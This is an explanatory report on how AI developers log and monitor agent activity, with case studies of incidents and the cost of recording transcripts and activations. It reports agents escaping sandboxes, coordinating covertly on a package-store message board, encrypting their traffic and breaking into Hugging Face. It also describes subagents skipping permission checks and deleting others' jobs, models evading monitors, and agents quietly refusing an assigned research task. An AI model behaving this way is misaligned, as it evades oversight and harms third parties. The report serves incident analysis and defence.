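Logging can also stop because someone turned off a different system. Anthropic pays people, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that this traffic had bypassed the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

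The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. The traffic carried a flag (a setting attached to each request) that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the recording of anything the classifiers would have flagged.

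So nobody received an alert or could later look up a list of suspicious exchanges, but the raw transcripts remained. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get a model to misbehave.

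Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and a random 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have been put to harmless or harmful use. This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts, since staff read only 92.

If the exchanges were spread evenly over the period, a 30-day retention window would have left Anthropic with about 9 per cent of them, or 12 million, to review. It could have said very little about the other 121 million.

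The published explanation is the misapplied flag. Anthropic does not cite cost, delay or storage. Cost would be an implausible reason, because a list of flags takes up far less space than the transcripts Anthropic kept. An oversight is a better explanation, since Anthropic now writes that its previous risk report, from February, did not consider the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

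A flag that turns off blocking may have a sensible purpose, because researchers who test whether a model can give dangerous answers need to see those answers. But they don't need logging to stop as well. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineering post on the blog yage.ai, recommends that logging continue whether or not blocking is on.

Turning off both together also removed the easiest way to notice the mistake. An empty list of flags looks the same whether the users are harmless or the classifier is off. To tell these apart, an operator needs some idea of how many flags to expect. If flags arrive independently at an average rate of λ a day, the chance of seeing none for n days is

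e^(−λn).

Sonnet 5's 1,197 flags over roughly 335 days average 3.6 a day. If flags arrived at random at that rate, about 3 per cent of days would have none, and a week without any would almost never happen. Most of these flags came from staff and red-teamers, who probably work in bursts, so the real stretches without flags would be longer. But even counting only the 62 other transcripts, the chance of a month without flags would be 0.4 per cent. An alarm triggered by 30 days without flags would very probably have exposed the gap in its first month or two, assuming the original classifiers flagged at a similar rate.

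The yage.ai post also recommends a more direct method: feeding the system an input that should trigger a flag and checking that it does. Doing this daily would reveal a broken logger within a day instead of eleven months. But the test input has to take the same route as real traffic. A daily test on Anthropic's public API would have passed throughout, because the failure affected only the human-feedback platforms.

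Anthropic writes that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This conclusion is reasonable because a formal risk review had missed the gap.

### Research workloads that nobody was watching

AI developers tend to build their safeguards for the products they sell. Their own experiments may run on separate systems without the same monitoring. Researchers also often turn off the safeguards when they test what a model can do, because the filters would otherwise affect the results.

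In its technical report on the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI says it had long used programs to check its models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Before the attack, this monitoring had been "particularly focused on internal coding usage", not research workloads such as the cybersecurity test the agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face.

The agents' reasoning was logged but not monitored. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed stored chains of thought from one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible. It found that the model had probed its surroundings in unauthorised ways more and more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply.

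OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for its results) and to evaluations of its most advanced models. It aims to cover every workload where a model can use tools. The monitors check the available reasoning, the tool calls and sequences of actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, the system pages someone at any hour. If the teams on call can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

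According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but OpenAI made this estimate after learning what the agents had done. Staff also have to act on an alert. A security tool had already flagged related activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

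OpenAI does not say why it had concentrated on coding. Cost may explain the missing monitoring, because reading every chain of thought costs far more than storing it, but this is only an inference. The logs existed in this case, and the cost of reading them would not explain it if they had been missing.

In a post from 31 August, Anthropic writes that its monitoring work had also left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

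Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If a monitor ends a task whenever it catches the model cheating, the model loses the reward and may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. Anthropic modified its new classifier for training environments to avoid creating this incentive, and a developer could reasonably hesitate to add monitors to training for the same reason. But storing a transcript doesn't change the reward, so this risk isn't a reason to leave training unlogged.

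### How much do developers monitor?

Outsiders know little about how much of the agent activity at AI developers is monitored. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the best attempt to find out. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents internally, and access to their most capable internal models.

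METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring measures. METR uses "opportunity" to mean whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards, so its conclusion implies that monitoring in early 2026 was not complete enough to rule one out.

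A reader can't use the report to rank the four companies or to work out what share of each one's activity somebody checks. Companies could redact information about themselves, and they could withdraw without public notice until they had approved what METR would publish about them. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies.

Anthropic has published more about itself, including the shares of internal traffic that its automated monitors read after the fact. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's risk report lists shares ranging from all of some kinds of agent traffic to well below 1 per cent of others. A second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers for manual review. A METR staff member tested this system for three weeks and found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

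Broad monitoring can miss a problem if people look only at its summary. In one Anthropic experiment, several Claude agents were searching for training data that would make a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to refine existing methods instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this in a shared notebook. Other agents followed its example. The automated scores looked normal, and the researchers found out only three days later, when somebody wondered why progress was slow and read the notebook. They lost only three days because the agents had recorded their refusal in plain text.

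### An agent without a log

In another incident in Anthropic's risk report, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started subagents and, because of outdated instructions, ran them without permission checks. The subagents were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs running on the cluster.

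People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. According to ai.rud.is, the company acknowledges that it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

The uncertainty matters because the two explanations require different responses. If the agent confused its own jobs with other people's, better labels or narrower permissions might be enough. If it knew whose jobs they were and deleted them to free up capacity, the problem is in the model and could recur on any system the model can reach. A transcript would have shown which jobs the agent had listed before the deletion and perhaps what it had written about them. Anthropic could revise its explanation of the cybersecurity break-ins weeks later because it had the transcripts, but its explanation of the deletion is still a guess, though probably a sensible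 one.

In its account, Anthropic attributes the missing record to a lack of coverage and doesn't cite cost. The company says blocking controls it has since introduced would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. However, blocking that behavior doesn't create a record of later accidents of other kinds.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that, as of mid-August, its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on the most sensitive clusters. By the end of the month, Anthropic had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents and was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Its longer-term goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to collect and keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them.

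Outsiders can't easily check such a goal unless the company publishes what the total includes. After Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, US congressman Greg Casar listed the questions he considered unanswered in a follow-up letter published by his office. They included which period, models and types of evaluation the runs came from. He also asked whether the company could confirm that there were no other incidents. It could not have correctly confirmed this, because the first review had missed the January break-in.

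An operator can estimate its logging coverage by comparing its log with a count from another system. The model provider bills for the tokens used in every call, whether or not the harness logs the call. Suppose the provider bills the shop for 2.5 billion tokens in a month, but the shop's logs record only 2.1 billion. About 16 per cent of the shop's usage is missing from the log, and a breakdown of the bill by API key might show that the refund agent is the source. The comparison takes little work, but it can't detect an employee who runs an agent on a personal account.

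## Recording model internals: reasoning text, activations and replay

Even if the shop logged every run, its log would contain only what passed between the harness and the model. To find out why the agent paid the account ending in 9031, an investigator may need evidence from inside the model. The chain of thought takes no more space than other text, but providers often withhold it. Activations can take hundreds of thousands of times as much space as the corresponding text. Instead of storing them, an AI developer can recompute them later by running the model again, provided it still has the model and the complete text.

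### Why operators rarely get the full reasoning

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers from the time of GPT-5.5, says that the API does not expose the model's raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary only on request, and may first have to verify their organisation. OpenAI still charges for the reasoning as output and reports its length. In one of the guide's sample responses, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer pays for all 1,186 but could log the text of only 162.

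Other providers had similar policies in 2025. Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only summaries for its Claude 4 models, and Google offered summaries for Gemini on request. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines gets everything the model writes. LiteLLM is a gateway that gives many providers' models a common format, and its documentation page *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* lists twelve services that return reasoning in the same field. That field may contain the full text or a summary, so an audit log should record which one it holds.

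Providers' stated reasons for withholding raw reasoning text do not include storage, and 1,024 tokens of reasoning take up about 4 KB. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. For monitoring, OpenAI wanted the reasoning to show what the model was really considering, so it did not want to train the model to reason politely, and it did not want to show customers the unpolished result. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its summaries were meant to prevent misuse.

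Summaries can also be missing. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, users of two older OpenAI models reported that this often happened just before a tool call. One of them guessed that the reasoning there was too short to summarise. In the refund run, the model might have explained its choice of account in its reasoning just before the tool call.

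Some operators discard the reasoning themselves. OpenRouter, another gateway, has a setting that leaves the reasoning out of the response. The model still produces it, so the setting makes the operator's log a little shorter but saves no computation.

OpenAI can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which customers with zero-data-retention terms need. The harness stores the encrypted block and sends it back with the next request so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, reports tests in which the API rejected every block the blogger altered but accepted genuine blocks he sent again. He could also see a block's length, though not its content. An operator could keep the blocks in its audit log and hope that the provider would decrypt them after an incident. But if genuine blocks can be reused, finding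 one in a run's log may not prove that it belongs to that run.

### What reasoning text adds to a record of actions

Most evidence on the value of reasoning text comes from tests of monitors, which must spot problems without a complaint to guide them. In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025), when nothing pushed the agents to disguise their reasoning, monitors that read only the reasoning caught about 96 to 98 per cent of harmful behaviour in agent tasks, compared with 8 to 20 per cent for monitors that saw only the actions.

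The gap is probably smaller for an investigator who already knows that $180 is missing, because the tool calls and their results would show the note and the payment. The reasoning text might also show whether the model had recognised the note as suspicious, which was also the open question about EchoLeak.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on questions with misleading hints, which are similar to a planted note, and checked whether the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning, their answer or both. Someone who read only the answers would have missed 55.4 per cent of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. For two of the models, the figure was above 90 per cent. The models acknowledged the hint only in the answer in 0.5 per cent of cases, and nowhere in 11.8 per cent. The study tested single answers, so these percentages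 may not apply to agent runs.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors did much worse without the reasoning. (A looped model passes its input through the same layers several times.) In several examples, the reasoning still mentioned the cue behind the final answer, but the answer itself had become shorter and no longer mentioned it.

Reasoning can mislead a reader too. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes a test in which a small model judged whether answers violated a set of written principles, once with the chain of thought and once without it. In some cases, the judge flagged the violation when given only the answer but accepted the answer when also given the reasoning. Anthropic's monitors made a similar mistake when they accepted Claude Mythos 5's description of the real internet as a simulation. These mistakes are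 a good reason to examine the actions first, but they don't justify discarding the reasoning, since an investigator can ignore stored reasoning but can't recover it if it was never saved.

The chain of thought may be becoming less useful as evidence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no messages hidden in innocent-looking text and considers Astra better aligned than Sol, but it still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

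### How large a full record of activations would be

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Between layers, it represents the token as a list of numbers, and the length of this list is the model's width. Saving one list per layer takes

layers × width × bytes per number

for every token. A model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 2 bytes per number, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B, needs

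80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB per token. A million tokens of activations take up 1.3 TB, while their text takes up about 4 MB. The activations are roughly 330,000 times as large, and this count still leaves out the intermediate results inside each layer.

The 100-turn run from the cost example contains 210,000 tokens, so its activations would take up 275 GB, almost twice the 140 GB needed to store the model's 70 billion parameters. At Cloudflare's price for object storage, keeping the activations of this one run would cost $4.13 a month, about as much as the $4.18 that the run cost on Claude Opus 5.5.

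The argument for recording less is sound for activations. Storing them for a year would cost about $50 per run. At the earlier rate of one useful answer per 200,000 runs, each answer would have to be worth almost $10 million to justify the cost, compared with $145 for the text.

Activations are also hard to write to storage quickly enough. A model that produces 52.8 tokens a second generates 69 MB of activations a second for each user, or 4.4 GB a second for 64 users. The rate is higher during prompt processing, because the model processes prompts much faster than it generates text. Standard software for serving models does not expose activations by default. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents a tool that captures them. When the tool runs in the background, it passes activations through queues of limited length, and the operator chooses what happens when a queue overflows. The record could therefore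 lose data under heavy load, much as telemetry does.

### Keeping one layer, a few tokens or a score

A developer can save a small part of the activations. The table shows what several ways of doing this would cost at the Cloudflare price. "One token per turn" could mean the last token before each tool call.

| Record | Size for the 100-turn run | Storage for a million runs, per year | What it omits |
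|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | 275 GB | $49.5 million | Intermediate results inside layers |
| One layer, every token | 3.4 GB | $619,000 | Anything visible only in other layers |
| Every layer, one token per turn | 131 MB | $23,600 | Activations for all other tokens |
| One layer, one token per turn | 1.6 MB | $295 | Other layers and other tokens |
| One 2-byte probe score per token | 0.42 MB | $76 | Everything the probe doesn't measure |
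| Text only | 0.84 MB | $151 | All activations |

Researchers who build detectors already choose between storing activations and recomputing them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing activations on disk for experiments that use a single layer. It contrasts this with the approach of Anthropic's researchers, who used several layers and recomputed the activations during training. The paper attributes the difference to storage cost and loading time, which both grow with the number of layers. Storage is therefore a documented reason for keeping less data, though this data was for research, not an audit log.

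Saving activations for only some tokens requires choosing those tokens before anything has gone wrong. If the shop's provider saved them only for the last token before each tool call, it would have activations from just before the payment, but not from when the model processed the instruction below the forty blank lines. The later activations might still contain traces of how the model had interpreted the instruction, since a model draws on earlier text at every step, but nobody could count on that in advance.

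A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and produces a score, such as the probability that a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind multiplies each number x in the list by a learned weight w, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·x + b).

More elaborate probes combine many tokens, but they don't need to keep the activations either. One type that Kramár and colleagues describe takes a weighted average over the whole text. When token n+1 arrives, the software updates the average A with

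Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + β(v − Aₙ),

where v is the value the probe computes for the new token and β is that token's share of the total weight. It then discards the token's activations. Each such average needs only two stored numbers, however long the text is.

A score is half the size of the text, but it measures only what the probe was trained to detect. A probe for cyberattacks would probably have given the refund run a low score throughout. Nobody can turn a stored score back into activations or calculate a different score from it.

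This matters because probes improve. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a simple linear probe missed 14 per cent of attacks in short prompts but 99 per cent in very long ones. The design they selected missed 9 per cent in short prompts and 3 per cent in very long ones. An operator that had kept only the old probe's scores would see few warnings for its longest runs, even if they contained attacks. It could not apply the better probe to those runs unless it could recompute the activations.

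Auditors can use stored full activations to answer questions that nobody thought of when the activations were recorded. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating activations into text. One copy of the model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another is trained to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

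The same method can reveal a user's gender or occupation if the model could infer it from the conversation. Stored activations therefore need the same privacy protection as the text.

### What developers scan in production

AI developers mostly use probes to raise an alarm while the model is running. Google DeepMind's work on probes informed the ones it has deployed in Gemini. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip design, Anthropic uses a probe to read Claude's activations for all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more thorough check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that the first stage of such a system can use little computing power and be fairly inaccurate, because it only escalates exchanges and does not refuse them. Using a small classifier as the first stage reduced the computing overhead by a factor of 5.4, and the researchers then added probes to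 reduce it further.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own agents. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes classifiers that inspect activations at every token the model generates and escalate concerns to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that all this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used by the monitored models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0", below a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation.

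The August post describes scanning activations and does not mention keeping them. No developer appears to have announced that it archives activations from its production traffic. Storage cost is the obvious explanation, but this is an inference.

A probe on its own adds far less than 20 per cent overhead. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe with about 350,000 parameters on a model with 501 billion. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by 4.8 per cent when it shared a GPU with the model and by 0.6 per cent when it had its own. With both detectors set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless transcripts in a calibration set, the probe detected 93.1 per cent of the harmful passages in agent transcripts, compared with 72.7 per cent for Kimi K3, a large model that read the text.

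The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it was trained for this task on more than a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model that got one call per passage. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe had a higher false-alarm rate than Kimi K3 (0.56 per cent against 0.03 per cent), although Kimi K3 scored whole sessions in that test. The probe is also designed to detect misuse by people, so its scores might reveal little about an agent that misbehaves on its own initiative. Other probes target that problem. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that it found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task.

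Customers of closed models can't run these probes, because the provider doesn't give them the activations. *Rogue AI agents*, a LessWrong post by an interpretability researcher, points out that they have to trust the provider with this layer. Operators of open-weight models can train their own probes. The researcher's team trained some to classify the risk of a tool call just before the model made it, and these were 90.3 per cent accurate on GPT-OSS 20B and 88.5 per cent accurate on Gemma 3 27B. The post acknowledges that such probes may partly pick up clues already in the text. To that extent, their scores would add little to a complete transcript.

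### Recomputing activations from the text

Developers don't have to store activations if they can recompute them by feeding the recorded transcript, including everything the model wrote, back into the same model. The model doesn't choose any words and the harness doesn't run any tools, so the replay can't take a different course from the original run, which is the main problem with rerunning an agent. The activations should match the originals apart from small rounding differences.

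Alfano and colleagues obtained all their training data this way, by passing recorded transcripts through the model, including transcripts written by other models. Processing the 210,000 tokens of the 100-turn run would cost about $1.05 at the $5 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for cache writes on Claude Opus 5.5. If one run in 100,000 needs an investigation, a developer with a million runs would spend about $10 recomputing activations, compared with $49.5 million a year to store them all.

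Some questions require running the model again. An investigator might want to confirm that the recorded input leads to the recorded payment, or to change the input and see whether the agent still pays, as Anthropic did when it resampled its break-in transcripts. Reproducing the payment exactly also requires the sampling settings and the seed, because the software uses a random number to pick each token. The settings include the temperature, which determines how often the software picks less likely tokens. The seed is the number from which the software generates its random numbers.

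tianpan.co recommends logging all these settings, along with the seed if there is one, the full descriptions of the available tools, and the version of any search index that supplied text to the model. The settings take up well under a kilobyte per call. The post gives an example of how they go missing: a team doesn't log the temperature because everyone knows the default.

### What breaks a replay

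Even with the same seed, a model may write something different the second time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 equals 1. The order can depend on the type of chip and on how many users' requests the server processes together in a batch. The effect on the probabilities is tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the software picks, and all the text after that may differ.

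In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. Longer runs are less likely to repeat exactly. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, the 100-turn run, with its 50,000 output tokens, has a 0.7 per cent chance of an identical repeat (0.9999^50,000).

The company's solution, batch-invariant computation, makes the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but it is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) measured the slowdown on a server handling eleven requests at once. When one request needed reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and throughput fell by 56 per cent to about 415 tokens a second. The paper suggests that this may be why deterministic inference (running a model so that the same input always gives the same output) is mostly used for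 debugging and verification.

Reproducible inference has since become faster. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to a fixed shape so that other requests and their order of arrival don't affect the result. In tests on three large models, it produced identical outputs with 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than batch-invariant computation. Those gains are relative to that slow method, not to ordinary inference. A developer that only wants activations can avoid the slowdown entirely, because it already has the text and doesn't need the model to generate it again.

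Every form of replay needs the original model. According to METR's report, as recounted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), METR could not query the main model involved after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. It was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Storage cost is an unlikely reason for the lack of access, because even a model ten times the size of Llama 3 70B would cost about $21 a month to store. A security restriction seems more likely, but that is a guess. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but this helps an outside investigator only if Anthropic agrees to run the old model.

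A replay should use the recorded tool results and keep every tool disconnected. Otherwise, a new call to the customer-record tool would return a harmless page if the thief has deleted the note, and a new call to the payment tool could send the thief another $180. This approach works only if nobody truncated the recorded results.

The operator may not know exactly what the model processed. When a harness sends earlier reasoning back to OpenAI's API, OpenAI ignores any blocks it considers irrelevant to the current tool calls. The shop could therefore log everything it sent and still not know which earlier reasoning the model processed when it made the payment.

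## What investigators could reconstruct after agent incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published an account based on different records, so the incident is an unusually good test of what agent logs can establish.

### The attack and the warnings before it

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a given vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which should have isolated them from the internet and from one another. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted.

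According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some found that they could leave messages for other agents in Artifactory, and some exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and getting disallowed internet access | None on record |
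| 27 June | A security tool flags an agent probing the network. Responders trace this to an ExploitGym run that uses Artifactory as a message board | The staff on call advise that the run can continue |
| 4–5 July | Agent traffic overloads Artifactory, and responders find that agents have gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory and resumes its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board, reach the internet again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
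| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | The next day, OpenAI asks whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | OpenAI starts to stop the ExploitGym runs within six hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | It informs Hugging Face and goes public the next day |

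OpenAI had enough information to act before 8 July. The responders who handled the June alert already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. But OpenAI writes that in early July, neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. More logging would not have fixed this, because the responders had seen the evidence and the information apparently did not reach those leaders. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

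Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI's investigators had found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attackers had used them. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

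OpenAI could still tell that agents wrote their first file to Artifactory on 20 April, 91 days before it made the connection, and that the first message on the original board dated from 12 May. If it had kept records for only 30 days, it would have lost those showing how the message boards began.

### What each party held

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) drew on more than 17,000 logged events. The company could tell from these that an autonomous system had attacked it over a weekend, but not which model was behind the attack.

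Hugging Face published a fuller account eleven days later, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July.

Hugging Face had not recorded all of this itself. Before reaching the company, the agents had taken over a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open to the public, and they ran the rest of the attack from there. While shutting the attack down, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them with its own server logs. A victim can't count on finding such logs, since the agents were already cleaning up on the last day, according to noze.

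Much of the log was unreadable at first because the agents had split up, compressed and encrypted what they sent. A simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face eventually recovered. The company found the rest after working out how to reproduce the agents' key. This worked because the log kept the full text. A length limit that cut the encrypted blocks could have made some of them impossible to decode.

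Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and using its own machines also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

Some of the most useful findings established that something had not happened. Network logs ruled out a bulk download of one internal database, and a review of the source code found no unauthorised changes. Such findings require a complete record of the relevant route, because half of the network log might have been enough to prove a large download but not to rule one out.

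OpenAI held the transcripts of its agents' runs, with their chains of thought, and the contents of the message board. The board was a by-product of the agents' cheating and was not designed as a log, but it became one of the outside researchers' two main sources.

| Record | Held by | What it could establish | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 17,600 recovered actions, matched with server logs | Hugging Face | What the agents did to its systems and which data they reached | Who ran the agents, and why they attacked |
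| Transcripts with chains of thought | OpenAI | What each agent did and how it reasoned beforehand | The exact time of most actions |
| More than 70,000 messages and files from the board | OpenAI | How the agents divided up the work | What they sent through other channels |

Hugging Face wanted to see OpenAI's records too. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them. Caution is reasonable because the transcripts contain credentials and descriptions of exploitable flaws. But when such records are withheld, the victim of an agent incident may have to rely on someone else's interpretation of the most informative evidence.

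### Six days at OpenAI

That reading came from two researchers at METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied model credits and could redact non-public information from their report.

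On the first visit, the researchers received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To estimate how much this selection had missed, the researchers drew random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

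The researchers had already asked for a broader set of transcripts on 3 August. They offered to continue without it if their report described the limitation, and OpenAI chose that option because a complete set would have taken much longer. After the 30 per cent result, OpenAI collected a complete set by searching for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the researchers' total to about 1,300.

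With about 285 transcripts, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With 1,300, they could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and follow large projects from one agent to the next. They also found behaviour that their first search for deception had missed. The smaller set had been selected specifically for its relevance to the attack, but it left out most of what had happened.

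Wijk and colleagues then repeated their test on 100 random messages from the larger set. For 93 of them, an AI model they used found the exact action that had sent the message. For another six, it found the agent but not the action, and it could not trace the last one. The researchers conclude that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, and that their data capture a bit over 90 per cent of it.

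These estimates come from a small sample. If 93 of 100 random messages are traceable, the true share could plausibly be from 86 to 97 per cent. A separate estimate, based on how often the sandboxes had reset, put the resulting loss at 3 to 4 per cent, which is consistent with the sample.

The test also can't detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because it starts from messages on the board. The search for the 1,196 transcripts has the same weakness, although the earlier set, which OpenAI selected by looking for signs of the break-in, partly makes up for it. An operator with two independent records of the same activity can use this method with little effort, but some events may be missing from both.

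### The cost of reading the transcripts

The investigation used about $400,000 in model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average transcript was 5 million tokens long, which is only a guess, the whole set contained 6.5 billion. At the pace assumed earlier, ten hours for 210,000 tokens, one person would need about 150 years of full-time work to read it all. The text would take up 26 GB, which Cloudflare would store for about 40 cents a month.

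Speed was also a constraint. OpenAI first let the researchers process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. They searched the full set of transcripts for twelve types of behaviour. At 5 million tokens per transcript, the twelve searches would take about 33 hours at the lower limit and a little over three at the higher one. The researchers still did not have time to read much of the analysis that some of these searches produced.

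Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was awkward because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It made mistakes that the researchers caught only later. It missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart. When it summarised an agent's submission of malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, it did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

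Investigators are less sure of their findings when an incident's log is too long for people to read through. Part of this uncertainty comes from how the log is read, and a more complete log would not remove that part.

### The gaps and their causes

| Gap | Cause | Was it cost, delay or storage? |
|---|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within its time and compute limits | Yes, documented |
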